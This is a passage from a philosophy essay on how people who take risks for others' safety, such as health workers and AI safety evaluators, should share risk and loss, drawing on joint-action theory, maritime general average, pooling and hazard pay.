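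Merely having the same goal doesn't give anyone this standing. *Walking Together* (Gilbert 1990) describes Sue Jones and Jack Smith, who happen to be walking side by side. Each wants to continue and knows that the other does, and they may even have said so. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may be disappointed, but she isn't entitled to complain. She gains that entitlement if Jack asks to join her and she says yes.

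Suppose the four evaluators agreed to get the client to act on whatever they found. Ruth can then demand that the others confirm the finding if the client asks them. It is less clear that she can demand that they cover part of her lost salary. A joint commitment requires the parties to pursue their goal, and once the client has delayed the release, they have achieved it. Paying Ruth's rent afterwards would not advance that goal, unless they also agreed to look after whoever signed. Gilbert also holds that these obligations are not moral, since people who do wrong together have them too. A moral claim to shared risk would therefore need some further basis.

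In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) tries to explain joint action through the intentions of individuals. If you and I are going to Boston together, each of us intends that we both go, partly because of the other's intention. Our plans fit together, each of us adjusts to what the other does, each would drop the plan if the other did, and all of this is common knowledge between us. If you then need help with your luggage, my own intention puts rational pressure on me to help, because I intend for you to make the trip too.

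Bratman (1992) listed commitment to mutual support among the features of shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003) explains in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* that Bratman weakened this to a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstances. By that standard, colleagues who would check Ruth's figures but wouldn't risk a day's pay for her could still be cooperating with her.

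Bratman thinks that if I leave you struggling with the luggage, I am being irrational but haven't necessarily violated an obligation to you. A string quartet whose members all insisted that they owed each other nothing could still play together. He accepts that obligations are common in joint activities, but thinks they come from sources such as assurances rather than from the joint activity itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* connects this view with T.M. Scanlon's principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created in others.

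Bratman's explanation fits Ruth's case better. If her colleagues told her "we're behind you" before she signed, they created an expectation that does not end when the client delays the release, though her claim on them is weaker if they were careful to promise nothing. Gilbert's account also bars participants from leaving without the others' consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find this too strong. An evaluator who takes a better job halfway through a project should give her colleagues fair notice, but it is hard to believe that she needs their permission.

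Joint action also determines whose burden the risk is. If the four decide together that the warning must go out under somebody's name, and Ruth supplies hers, her risk is part of the burden of something all four are doing. The principle of fair play then applies among the four as a small scheme of their own. Nozick's objection about benefits nobody asked for does not apply here, because the colleagues chose the project and knew what it involved. Even Simmons, who thinks the public owes Ruth nothing, could agree that her colleagues owe it to her to share the burden.

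The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker proposal, by the philosopher Sarah Stroud, that taking part in a joint activity gives people a moral permission that can outweigh some of their duties to outsiders. If that is right, Ruth's colleagues are at least allowed to help her before they help a neighbour in greater need.

### Why colleagues should not pay for everything

Ruth's colleagues might reply that they have already contributed. If each of them spent 200 hours on the tests, as she did, nobody owes anybody for the hours. But only Ruth took the risk of signing. The reply is more convincing from someone who signed a similar report last year, because he has already taken that kind of risk once and would be taking it again.

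The debt of Ruth's fellow participants comes mainly from their part in the decision to send the warning, and from any risk they passed to her by refusing to sign. They could also point out that the report protects them no more than anyone else in the city, so if debts were proportional to benefits, they would owe no more than anyone else. But that would be a good objection only if their debt depended entirely on what they gained.

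Others can also use a debt among colleagues as an excuse not to help. If the other three replace Ruth's salary, the consultancy can dismiss her knowing that she will be all right, and the city gets its protection for nothing. Colleagues also can't do much about risks that come from how institutions work. Dwyer and Tsai attribute part of the uneven risk from HIV to the lack of universal health coverage in the United States, because patients without insurance turned to public hospitals. A nurse at a private clinic could not have changed where those patients went, however generous she was with her colleagues.

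This is a good reason for expecting the consultancy and the public to pay first, but it doesn't cancel what colleagues owe. For example, they could lend Ruth a few months' rent while she pursues her claim against the consultancy, and take the money back if she wins. Public money can also raise questions of fairness among the participants. During the SARS epidemic, the Taiwanese government gave doctors who treated SARS patients about $300 a day in extra pay, and nurses about $150. Dwyer and Tsai think this was unfair because the difference in pay did not correspond to the risk of exposure.

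### What only colleagues can give

Perhaps, then, employers and governments should provide the money, and colleagues should provide the help that only they can give. Another evaluator could sign the next report in Ruth's place, and colleagues who saw the tests could contradict the consultancy from their own knowledge if it claims that she exaggerated the finding.

The Taiwanese interviews give this division some support. The health workers complained about equipment, family life and the distribution of risk, but they were most troubled by obstacles to treating patients. One resident had heard that one of his patients died after being transferred to another unit, where staff had not intubated the patient in time because of SARS. Extra pay would not have solved that problem, but colleagues in the other unit perhaps could have.

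Refusing to shun someone is a more complicated example. Dwyer and Tsai describe a nurse who waited in uniform at the bus stop near her hospital after her shift. The bus didn't stop because the driver and passengers wanted to avoid any risk of infection. Members of the public shunned her, so anyone can owe a health worker this kind of decency. But only people who hire evaluators can decide not to hold the report against Ruth when she applies for a job.

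If only one person can help, that explains why a duty falls on that person, but not why there is a duty at all. Suppose a technician was repairing a printer in the office while the evaluators discussed the results. He could testify for Ruth as well as anyone, and he would have to tell the truth if a court called him. But Ruth could hardly reproach him for not volunteering at the risk of his job, as she could reproach a colleague who had encouraged her to sign and then said nothing.

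Testifying is also a way of sharing the risk, because a colleague who speaks up for Ruth may lose his job too. His support may also make her safer, since the consultancy would probably find it harder to dismiss four evaluators than one. Most colleagues mainly owe this kind of help, but some owe money. If the four agreed beforehand to split any loss, the others must pay their shares when the consultancy dismisses her, even if the consultancy ought to pay.

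### When an effort is joint

Participants owe each other these additional debts when their effort is joint, meaning that they share an aim, depend on one another in pursuing it, and know both of these things about each other. Many people who work on the same problem do not meet these conditions and owe each other none of these debts.

Sharing an aim takes more than wanting the same thing to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to the same shelter when it rains. A dance troupe could make the same movements in a performance, but only the dancers would be doing something together, because each runs as part of what they are all doing.

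Participants depend on one another if what the others do affects the success of the work or the risk each of them runs. The second kind of dependence matters more for sharing risk. Players in a quartet have only the first kind, because they need each other to make music but are in no more danger if one of them stays home.

The participants must also know that they share an aim and depend on each other, since people can hardly let each other down if none of them knew that the others were relying on them. Gilbert requires them to express their readiness to take part as well, but a debt of fairness does not require this, at least where people keep accepting each other's help and know that others are counting on theirs. An explicit agreement makes the debt firmer and clarifies what it includes.

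A hospital ward meets all three conditions. The nurses are trying to treat the same patients, someone else has to cover a missed shift, and everyone can read the rota. They need not like one another or work for the same reasons. Gilbert points out that people can act together while privately hoping for different things, so a nurse who works only for the money still owes her colleagues her share of the night shifts.

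Rival companies usually meet only some of the conditions. Two drug companies may both want to end an epidemic, and each may know that the other is working on a vaccine, but each is trying to finish first. If one abandons its trial, the other bears no additional risk and may welcome this. Rivals can still be part of a joint effort, though. Merchants who compete on shore depend on the same ship at sea, and under the maritime rule of general average they divide the loss when the captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship.

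Strangers who work on the same problem may meet none of the conditions. If two chemists are looking for an antidote to the same nerve agent and have never heard of each other, neither can make the other's work more dangerous by giving up. Each owes the other only what any beneficiary of the other's work would owe. That changes if they begin to divide the experiments between them, even if they never meet. Gilbert allows that people can be jointly committed without knowing each other personally.

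### A team, a company and a field

People on the same AI safety team usually meet the conditions. Ruth's colleagues wanted the client to act on the finding, and all four knew that the client needed one of them to sign the report. They should have offered to draw lots. Since Ruth signed, her colleagues owe her their testimony, and one of them should sign the next report. But suppose one colleague honestly believed that the model's instructions would not produce a working nerve agent. Then he didn't share the aim of sending that warning, so he had no duty to sign it or share the consequences. He would still owe Ruth an honest account of what the tests found.

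An AI company is a much looser group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and contributes to its effort, but cares only about a career and a mortgage, and so isn't obviously committed to the race. Many employees of an AI company are in the same position with its safety work. An accountant who processes the red team's expenses has not joined in the testing, and owes the testers little more than any other beneficiary does. But an engineer whose job is to repair the faults they find is a participant, because the testers take their risks for nothing if she ignores their reports. Having the same employer matters more for what the employer owes the testers than for what their colleagues owe them.

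Most people in the field are strangers to one another. A red-teamer in London and a researcher in Toronto may both hope to prevent a catastrophe, but if one resigns, the other is usually in no more danger. Smaller joint efforts can still form among them, such as the 2024 open letter asking for a safe harbor. Anyone who openly signs such a letter joins a common request, partly in the hope that a company will find it harder to punish hundreds of critics than one. If a developer closed one signatory's account because of the letter, the others would owe that person a public objection, though they probably would not owe them a salary.

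Suppose Ruth applies to a testing firm in another country, where the manager has read about her case and worries that she will be trouble. He has never worked with her, and nothing he did added to her risk. If he owes her anything for the report, he owes it as one of the people it made safer. But hardly anyone else who benefited can offer her a job in the kind of work she lost, and he can meet his part of the debt by judging her application on its merits.

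## How to divide the risk fairly

People who agree that they should share a risk can still disagree about how much each should take. Five rules come up most often, some for dividing the exposure and others for dividing the loss. Each gives a bad answer in some cases.

### Five rules

The simplest rule is equal exposure. If a task carries a chance of harm *p* and *n* people can do it, each runs a chance of *p*/*n*. Hospitals needed such a rule in 2020 for intubation, because staff who put a breathing tube into a patient's airway may inhale a lot of virus. *'Your country needs you'* describes a hypothetical department with 100 eligible anaesthetic staff, of whom 50 volunteer. Each volunteer runs twice the extra risk they would if all 100 took turns, and the other 50 run none. A lottery would at least give everyone the same chance of being in the exposed group. A rota seems better still, because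 a department that knows which procedures are most dangerous can count them and make sure nobody does more than their share.

Equal shifts may not mean equal exposure. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Risk Factors and Experiences of Health Care Workers* covers the Vancouver area from March 2020 to March 2021. Care aides and practical nurses there had 2.73 times the odds of infection that medical staff had, although the difference was clear in only one of the three periods compared. The same exposure can also be much more dangerous for one person than for another. A 64-year-old anaesthetist with weak lungs is far more likely to die of an infection than a healthy 30-year-old colleague, so it would be a mistake to give them the same number of intubations.

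Equal expected loss corrects for this by making each person's chance of harm, multiplied by the size of their loss, come to the same figure: *p*₁ × *L*₁ = *p*₂ × *L*₂. If an infection would be ten times as dangerous for the older anaesthetist, she does one intubation for every ten that her colleague does. But the rule works badly for money. Suppose a director earns $400,000, a junior tester earns $50,000, and each would lose a year's salary if dismissed. A 2% chance of dismissal for the director and a 16% chance for the tester are both an expected loss of $8,000. The rule therefore gives the tester eight times the director's chance of losing her job, even though she probably has less savings.

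A third rule divides the loss *L* in proportion to benefit. If one person gains *b* from the effort and everyone together gains *B*, that person pays *L* × *b*/*B*. The people who gain most from safety work, and so pay most under this rule, are often those who were in the most danger. For example, a volunteer might injure himself while building a flood wall and lose $20,000 in wages. The wall prevents $90,000 of damage to a poor family's house by the river and $10,000 of damage to a rich neighbour's garden further up. Under this rule, the poor family owes the volunteer $18,000 and the neighbour owes him $2,000.

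Dividing the loss by ability to bear it would make the people up the hill pay most of that bill. Each person pays *L* × *a*/*A*, where *a* is what they could spare and *A* is what everyone together could spare. Becker's test of equal marginal sacrifice is similar. But what people can spare depends partly on how they have lived. If two colleagues have always earned the same, and one saved $100,000 while the other spent everything, the saver pays the whole loss. The rule is worse when a manager applies it to dangerous work, for example by giving nurses without children or debts every night on the infectious ward because they may seem to have the least to lose.

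The last rule exempts the vulnerable. If *m* of the *n* people are exempt, the chance for each of the others rises from *p*/*n* to *p*/(*n* − *m*). In a large organisation the increase can be small. *Staff risks stratification in preparation for COVID-19 in a tertiary healthcare facility* describes a Nigerian hospital where 746 staff volunteered for assessment and a committee recommended exempting 88 of them, most often because of pregnancy. Fifty of the 88 were nurses, but the nursing department had 776 staff, so the remaining nurses would have had only about 7% more work. On a ward of ten nurses, exempting four who were pregnant would have given each of the other six two-thirds more work.

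People exempted from exposure can still do other work. According to *COVID-19 preparedness and response at a large UK major trauma operating theatres*, one British department moved staff at medium risk to administrative jobs or to areas away from infected patients, and rotated the others as often as it could. Colleagues who take on the extra exposure also have a selfish reason to accept the exemption, because a vulnerable nurse who falls seriously ill needs a bed herself and leaves another gap in the rota.

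A team can combine these rules. When the risk is to health, it makes sense to exempt those who would suffer most and rotate the work among everyone else. When only money is at stake, one person can do the task and the others can help pay for any loss.

### General average

Merchants have divided losses at sea in proportion to benefit for well over a thousand years. If a crew threw goods overboard to lighten the ship, everyone whose property was at risk had to help cover the loss. *General Average* (1991), a review by the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, explains that this rule was known on the island of Rhodes and passed from there into Roman law. The rule is still in use. The Maritime Executive's *CMA CGM Invokes General Average After Cargo Hold Fire* reports that a shipping line invoked it in September 2026, after a fire aboard one of its newest container ships.

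Shipping contracts usually adopt a standard text, whose latest version is the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016). Under these rules, the owners share the loss from a sacrifice only if it was extraordinary, intentional, reasonable and made for the common safety of the property on the voyage.

"Extraordinary" excludes the normal costs of running a ship. If the crew damage the engines while the ship is afloat, the shipowner pays for the repairs. If the ship has run aground and is in danger, and the crew damage the engines trying to get it off, everyone shares the cost.

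The word "intentional" excludes accidental losses. In a fire, the owners share the damage from the crew's hoses, but not the damage from smoke or heat. So one merchant may have a claim for a soaked container while the owner of the scorched container next to it has none. The sacrifice must also be reasonable. A captain could hardly charge everyone for a load of new cars he threw overboard if dumping some gravel would have lightened the ship just as well.

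A sacrifice for the common safety has to protect the whole venture. UNCTAD explains that if the crew give something up to save only one merchant's goods, that merchant alone bears the cost. The danger must also be real, though it need not be immediate.

Suppose a ship worth $6 million carries two cargoes, one worth $3 million and the other $1 million. In a storm the captain throws the smaller cargo overboard, and everything else arrives undamaged. The storm put $10 million of property at risk and the sacrifice cost $1 million, so each owner bears a loss equal to 10% of the value of their property. The shipowner pays $600,000 and the owner of the larger cargo pays $300,000. The merchant who lost his goods receives that $900,000 and bears the remaining $100,000.

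The merchant whose goods were thrown overboard should contribute too, though this may seem harsh. If he recovered the full $1 million, the other two would each give up about 11% of their property and he would give up nothing, although the storm threatened his goods as much as theirs. The captain could just as easily have thrown out part of the other cargo. When everyone contributes at the same rate, no owner is better or worse off because of whose goods the captain chose.

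General average avoids the unfairness of the flood wall mainly because the people who benefit most at sea also tend to be the wealthiest. A merchant with $3 million of goods aboard gains three times as much from the sacrifice as a merchant with $1 million aboard, and is usually richer too. On the river bank, the family that gained most was the poorest. The maritime rule is therefore a good model for other efforts only where the people with the most at stake can also afford to pay the most.

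The owners also pay only for what finally reaches port. If seawater ruined the $3 million cargo later in the voyage, its owner would contribute nothing. The shipowner and the merchant would then divide the $1 million loss over $7 million of property, and the merchant would bear about $143,000 instead of $100,000. If the ship sank with everything aboard, nobody would owe anything. Eskens would presumably disagree, since she thinks a failed rescue can create a debt, but the owners would have no rescued property to pay it from.

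Critics have attacked general average for more than a century, mostly because it is expensive and a settlement can take years. Hardly any of them think it unfair. Professor Knut Selmer, whose 1958 critique is the most thorough, wanted insurance to replace almost all of the system but accepted that nobody could invent a fairer one.

Even so, the rule has not spread to land. UNCTAD found no writer who could name a legal system that makes neighbours share the owner's loss when firefighters pull down one house to stop a fire from reaching the rest of the street. Selmer's explanation is that loading a ship creates a community of danger, and that few other activities put different people's property in common danger so often. A small safety team is more like the ship than the street, because its members know who is taking part before the trouble starts and can agree on terms.

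Ruth's signature would meet most of the conditions. She signed deliberately and for the sake of other people's safety, and an evaluator's ordinary duties don't include losing her job. She didn't intend to lose it, but the crew of the grounded ship didn't intend to wreck the engines either, and the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* count that damage because the crew ran the engines knowing that they might break. The rules exclude lost markets, losses from delay and all indirect losses, so an adjuster, the specialist who works out what each owner pays, might allow Ruth her lost salary but nothing for the jobs she fails to get later.

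The maritime formula can be fairer than an equal split when colleagues have different amounts to lose. Suppose a client's complaint threatens the jobs of two people, one earning $300,000 and the other $100,000, and the higher earner saves the other's job by taking the blame and resigning. If they split his lost year's salary equally, she owes him $150,000, which is more than she would have lost by being dismissed. Under general average, they divide the $300,000 loss over $400,000 of combined salaries, so each bears 75% of a year's pay and she owes him $75,000. That is still a lot of money, but her share can never exceed what he saved her.

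### Sharing the task or sharing the loss

Four freelance testers examine AI systems together, and their clients want one named person to certify each report. Whoever certifies has a 10% chance each year of making a mistake that leads to a lawsuit and costs them $200,000. If one of the four, Helen, did all the certifying, she alone would run that risk.

If the testers rotate the post every three months, each has about a 2.5% chance of being sued each year and an expected loss of $5,000. If they pool the loss instead, each pays $50,000 if there is a lawsuit, no matter who certified, so the expected loss is again $5,000 (10% of $50,000). As with the lottery and the pool in Ruth's case, the two arrangements differ only if the harm happens, because under rotation one person then loses the full $200,000.

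So far the four have been equally good at the job. Now suppose that Helen is the expert, with a 10% chance of a lawsuit in a full year as certifier, and that each of the others would have a 20% chance. Under rotation, the team's average chance rises to (10% + 20% + 20% + 20%)/4, or 17.5% a year.

| Arrangement | Helen's expected yearly loss | Each other tester's | The team's total | Most that one person can lose |
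|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen certifies and bears the loss alone | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| All four rotate | $5,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $200,000 |
| Helen certifies and all four share the loss | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Sharing the loss is better here than sharing the exposure. Rotation costs the team an average of $15,000 more a year because it leads to more mistakes and therefore more lawsuits. Some of those mistakes would let a dangerous system through, which the testers are trying to prevent. A pool lets the team choose the certifier for her skill without making her bear the loss alone.

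Rotation still has some advantages. The others would learn the job, and if a year of practice brought their risk down to Helen's, taking turns would no longer add to the total risk. The team would also have someone ready to take over if Helen fell ill. A sensible compromise might be for the others to certify simple systems under her supervision while the pool covers everybody.

### Pooling among equals

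While Helen holds the post, the other three run no risk of a lawsuit, so they may wonder why they should join a pool. *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals* (Otsuka 2023) gives the best answer, although its subject is pensions. People starting their careers don't know how long they will live after they retire or how well their savings will do. Each can expect to gain from an agreement that gives much more to those whose savings would have run out and somewhat less to those who would have had plenty.

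Otsuka contrasts a pool formed in advance with asking people who know they are rich to support people who are already poor. Such support may also be a duty of justice, but it relies either on the generosity of the rich or on a "Robin Hood" to take their money. The pool relies on reciprocity, because each member promises to help the others in return for the same promise, before any of them knows who will need help.

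The four testers are not quite in this position, because they already know that Helen is the best certifier. If she would otherwise carry the risk alone, joining a pool would raise each of the others' expected loss from nothing to $5,000. But she can insist that they take turns instead. Compared with that, the pool halves the others' expected loss, leaves hers the same, and cuts the most that any of them can lose from $200,000 to $50,000. Everyone therefore gains, or at least loses nothing, if they start from a fair arrangement. The political philosopher John Rawls, on whose work Otsuka builds, also measured mutual advantage against a benchmark of equality.

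The starting point matters because an agreement can benefit both sides and still be unfair. Otsuka imagines surfers who have chosen not to work and are now very hungry. Capitalists offer them jobs on sweatshop terms. The surfers are better off accepting, but the capitalists have taken advantage of their hunger. If Helen badly needed the work and the others used this to make her bear every lawsuit alone, they would be taking advantage of her in much the same way.

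Helen could also point out that she risks her reputation as well as money. If she certifies all year, she runs a 10% chance of damaging it, compared with 2.5% under rotation. The others can afford to compensate her by covering her share of the bill. If they paid $66,667 each, their expected loss would be about $6,667 a year, still well below the $10,000 they would face by taking turns.

Whatever the terms, the testers need to settle them early. Otsuka points out that a scheme like this works only if members bind themselves in advance, so that no one can leave after learning they were lucky. If a client wins a lawsuit against Helen, for example, each of her colleagues would then be $50,000 better off outside the pool.

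### What a pool cannot cover

Some losses fall on one person no matter what the others have agreed. Dwyer and Tsai report that health workers in Taiwan worried during the SARS epidemic that they would die before their children had finished school. Scholarships and survivors' benefits can cover school fees, but nobody can replace a parent's influence on a child's education.

When the harm is death, it is much harder to choose between rotating the work and leaving it to an expert. Suppose the post carried a 1% yearly chance of death for Helen and a 2% chance for each of the three others. If she held it permanently, the yearly chance of a death would be 1%, and she would bear all of it. If the four took equal turns, her chance would fall to 0.25%, each of the others would run 0.5%, and the chance of a death would rise to about 1.75%. A pool could pay for a funeral and support a family, but it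 couldn't divide the death itself among the team. The team should first try to make the post safer or train the others. If neither is possible, it seems reasonable to accept a slightly higher total risk so that Helen doesn't bear all of it, but not to rotate in people who would very probably die at a task she could do safely.

Whether rotation reduces trauma depends on how the harm builds up. If a tester can read violent material for two weeks without lasting effects but not for two months, rotation can prevent the harm. If a single day is enough to give people nightmares for years, rotation only increases the number of people who have them. A team needs to know which case is closer to the truth before it draws up a rota.

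Risk to reputation is hard to divide for a different reason. The four testers could all sign every report, mainly so that no client could single out one of them. But a bad reputation doesn't shrink when more people share it, and an angry client may refuse to hire any of the four again.

Even a purely financial pool fails if all its members lose at once. If a client sued all four testers, none could help the others, and they would need money from outside the pool, such as from an insurer or a legal defence fund.

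Cover may also make people less careful. Suppose Helen could pay $5,000 a year for a second laboratory to check her results, which would cut the chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 6%. If she bore the whole $200,000 risk herself, the check would save her $8,000 on average, more than its price. In the pool, her share of that saving would be only $2,000, so she might not buy the check. Selmer had a similar worry about shipping, and thought that ending some of the sharing would encourage carriers to take better care of cargo.

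The simplest remedy is for the pool to pay for the check, so that each tester spends $1,250 to save $2,000. General average has two further safeguards: it covers only reasonable sacrifices, and an owner whose own fault caused the danger cannot claim a contribution. The testers couldn't exclude every mistake, since mistakes are what clients sue over, but they could refuse to pay if Helen certified a system she had never tested. It also helps that she would still bear a quarter of any loss herself, which is a reason to be cautious about relieving her of that share, even if the others can afford to.

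Cover can also improve people's decisions. In 1948 a committee of marine insurers argued that a captain must be free to choose whichever sacrifice will best save the ship, without worrying about who will pay for it. Selmer doubted that general average made much difference, because he thought captains rarely see the settlements and, in an emergency, act on their training and their instinct to save lives. Helen, however, has days to write a report, which gives her plenty of time to think about money. If she alone would pay for a mistake, she has a reason to leave out any fault she is only 80% sure of, however dangerous it would be.

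## How consent, pay and employment change what is owed

Rotating a task or pooling a loss makes sense only if the person who takes the risk has a claim on the others. An employer may deny that claim. If the consultancy dismissed Ruth, it could point out that she chose to become an evaluator, that every evaluator knows a bad report can anger a client, and that she was earning $150,000 a year. On this view, her salary paid her for everything the job involved, including the chance of losing it, and she is now asking to be paid again.

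The objection conflates consent with payment. Consent alone doesn't cancel a debt, since you still have to repay $100 that someone lent you willingly. If Ruth signed freely and knew what might happen, she can't complain that the consultancy tricked or forced her. But others can settle what they owe her for signing only by giving her something in return, so the objection depends on whether her salary paid for the risk.

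### When pay settles the debt

Suppose a diver can earn $60,000 a year inspecting harbour walls or $110,000 repairing oil rigs. Apart from pay, the jobs differ only in how dangerous they are. She reads the accident figures and chooses the rigs. She can't reasonably ask the company to pay for the risk again, because she knew about the danger, the wage was higher because of it, and she could have taken a decent job instead. Many people who take risks to protect others don't meet all three conditions.

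Health workers may not have known the risks when they chose their career. Thomas Kirsch, a doctor who worked in Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, denies that choosing a medical career amounts to accepting deadly risks. In *Heroism is Not a Plan*, Kirsch writes that practising medicine has been no more dangerous than working in an office since the introduction of antibiotics, and that nobody asks a 21-year-old considering medical school to agree to anything worse. In *Stopping exploitation*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2021) describe, without endorsing, the opposite view that after SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, another serious outbreak should not have surprised anyone who entered the profession.

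Both points can be true. People can know that epidemics happen without knowing how likely they are to die in one, and a wage can hardly include compensation for odds that neither side has thought about. Ruth likewise always knew that clients complain, but she and the consultancy agreed her salary long before this client demanded a name, and nobody had put her chance of dismissal at one in five until then.

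Even when everyone knows the risk, the wage may not reflect it. Giubilini and Savulescu compare extra risk to overtime. An employee may have a contractual duty to stay late, but the employer still has to pay for the additional hours. They argue that health workers should likewise be paid extra for risk beyond a reasonable minimum, unless their salary already includes that pay. As far as they know, Britain's National Health Service does not pay more for jobs because they are riskier.

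The comparison shows that someone can have a duty to take a risk and still have a claim to a return for taking it. The debate about a duty to treat tends to treat the duty and the claim as one question. If evaluators are like firefighters, Ruth may have been obliged to sign, but that doesn't show that she is owed nothing for signing. Her $150,000 salary doesn't show this either. If the consultancy pays just as much to evaluators who never sign anything, none of that salary is for the risk of signing.

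Refusal must also have been a real option. Giubilini and Savulescu define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of people whose bargaining position is too weak for them to refuse unfair offers. Coercion, by contrast, takes away options that people have a right to keep. A million-dollar offer to change jobs may be very hard to turn down, but it isn't coercive, because the person can keep their current job on the same terms. Telling Ruth to "sign or leave" is coercive if she was entitled to keep her job without signing. Moral language can also make refusal harder. *Pandem-ethics*, a 2026 article on health workers in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes Daniel Sokol's worry that the phrase "duty to treat" could be used to intimidate staff into work they find unacceptable.

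Some critics of hazard pay fear that large sums will tempt people to ignore the danger, but Giubilini and Savulescu think the greater problem is that people who badly need the money will accept small sums. Cassee (2021), in *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs*, shows how an apparently fair formula can make this problem worse. Suppose reciprocity requires each party's net benefit to be proportional to their contribution. Two people contribute equally to a project worth 8 units, and each could have made 1 unit working alone. Each therefore receives 4, for a net benefit of 3. One of them then gets an outside offer worth 3 units. If the forgone offer counts as a cost, total costs are now 3 + 1 = 4, leaving 4 units of net benefit, or 2 each. The person with the offer receives 3 + 2 = 5 and the other receives 1 + 2 = 3, although their contributions are still equal.

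Cassee sums up the result as "The less valuable options you have, the less you are given". In dangerous work, a tester with no other offers would get less than a colleague who runs the same risk and has several. One correction Cassee discusses sets the shares as if everyone had equally good alternatives. For a risky job, this means asking how much pay someone with a decent position elsewhere would want before accepting the danger. If a firm pays much less than that because its testers are desperate, it still owes them more, even though they agreed to the wage.

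When pay does meet these conditions, it can also settle what people other than the employer owe. The client's fees fund Ruth's salary. If that salary had included fair payment for the risk, the client would have compensated her through the consultancy and would owe her nothing more for it.

### Paying for the risk and paying for the harm

An employer can pay everyone who runs a risk, compensate those who are harmed, or do both, as the British armed forces do. *Compensation and hazard pay for key workers during an epidemic* (McConnell and Wilkinson, 2020) argues that if soldiers deserve these payments, so do nurses, cleaners, bus drivers and supermarket workers in an epidemic, because they too face unavoidable danger while providing essential services.

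The British armed forces add 14.5% to everyone's base pay for the dangers and ordinary hardships of military life. They add £29 a day in especially dangerous places, and between £2.81 and £20.21 a day for unpleasant work such as recovering bodies. McConnell and Wilkinson suggest that key workers might have deserved about £30 to £40 extra a day in the worst phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. Health workers' contracts, unlike soldiers', had no terms on hazard pay, and many porters and supermarket staff were earning close to the minimum wage.

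The danger these workers faced is less certain. McConnell and Wilkinson estimate 4 to 5 deaths a year per 1,000 frontline health workers, not far below the 6 per 1,000 that British forces suffered during the main fighting in Iraq. They assume that a fifth of frontline staff catch the disease and that 0.6% of those die. Reported deaths in the whole British health and social care workforce were then about 0.17 per 1,000 a year. That figure includes many people who never met an infected patient, and McConnell and Wilkinson expected the toll to rise. Even so, the gap is a good reason to base hazard pay on each person's actual exposure, because a flat rate for the whole workforce would pay some people far too much and others too little.

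Britain's armed forces have a no-fault scheme that pays injured soldiers and bereaved families without requiring proof of negligence. In 2020 the government offered £60,000 to the families of key workers who died of COVID-19. The family of a soldier who died in service received four times the soldier's annual salary, plus about 60% of the lost earnings for life. The army was running mobile COVID-19 testing stations, so a soldier and a civilian could have caught the disease doing much the same work and left their families with very different sums.

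Whether a worker should get both payments depends on what the second one can replace. A fair premium for Ruth's risk would be at least $30,000, her expected loss. With only that, she would be $30,000 ahead if she kept her job and $120,000 short if she lost it. She could in principle spend the premium on insurance, but few insurers would want to cover a loss that depends on whether the customer decides to sign something. If the consultancy instead promised to replace her whole salary, it would have little reason to pay the premium as well, except to compensate her for the worry and the possible damage to her career. When the danger is death, no later payment can compensate the person who dies, so the case for both paying in advance and looking after the family is much stronger.

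Paying people for harm is also difficult when no one can prove what caused it. McConnell and Wilkinson admit that it is usually impossible to know where a particular worker caught COVID-19. They would pay every worker who caught it, because they think it worse to leave out a minority who deserve the money than to pay a majority who don't. The cause of an evaluator's dismissal can be just as hard to prove. If the consultancy waits eight months and then lets Ruth go in a "restructuring", she may never be able to prove that the report was the reason. A fund for evaluators could presume that a damaging report caused any dismissal within the following year, unless the employer shows otherwise.

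### Answering for one's own choices

Luck egalitarianism offers a philosophical version of the objection that doesn't mention wages. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they result from bad luck, but not when they result from people's own choices. They call misfortunes that people cannot control "brute luck" and the bad results of gambles people chose to take "option luck". *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility* traces this distinction to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A child who catches an infection has bad brute luck, while someone who breaks a leg skiing has bad option luck and may have a weaker claim to help.

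In 2014 the American doctor Ian Crozier caught Ebola while treating patients in Sierra Leone. He could have stayed at home, and he must have known that the work was dangerous. Albertsen and Thaysen (2017) argue in *Distributive Justice and the Harm to Medical Professionals Fighting Epidemics* that luck egalitarianism therefore seems to give him no stronger a claim to treatment than the injured skier, and a weaker one than his own patients. They find this untenable. Treating Crozier out of charity wouldn't solve the problem, because his patients have at least as strong a claim to charity, so he would still come last when there weren't enough beds.

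Abandoning the idea of responsibility wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because Crozier and a reckless skier would then both have a full claim, with still no distinction between them. Albertsen and Thaysen consider several ways to keep the idea and reach a better answer. Society could require both men to have insurance and cover Crozier's premium, but if they are equally responsible for their risks, a luck egalitarian has no obvious reason to cover only his. Another option is to say that Crozier was merely doing his duty, and that people aren't responsible for the results of doing their duty. But doctors who stayed in America breached no duty, and praise for Crozier makes sense only if he chose to go. The fact that he didn't cause the epidemic explains why he shouldn't be worse off than doctors who never had the chance to go, but not why he shouldn't be worse off than those who had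 the chance and declined.

As their own solution, Albertsen and Thaysen argue that justice should hold people responsible only for the disadvantages they create, not for those they merely incur. People create a disadvantage if their actions mean that someone will suffer it when otherwise no one would, and merely incur it if it would otherwise have fallen on someone else. There would have been one fewer injury if the skier had stayed at home, but probably as many Ebola cases or more if Crozier had, since his work helped to stop the disease from spreading.

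This also gives a plausible limit. If a hospital already has all the doctors it can use, and another comes who foreseeably adds nothing, any infection he catches is an extra one and he is responsible for it. The same is true of well-meaning volunteers with no useful skills. An evaluator would be in a similar position if she insisted on adding her name to a finding that three laboratories had already confirmed, when the client needed no further signature.

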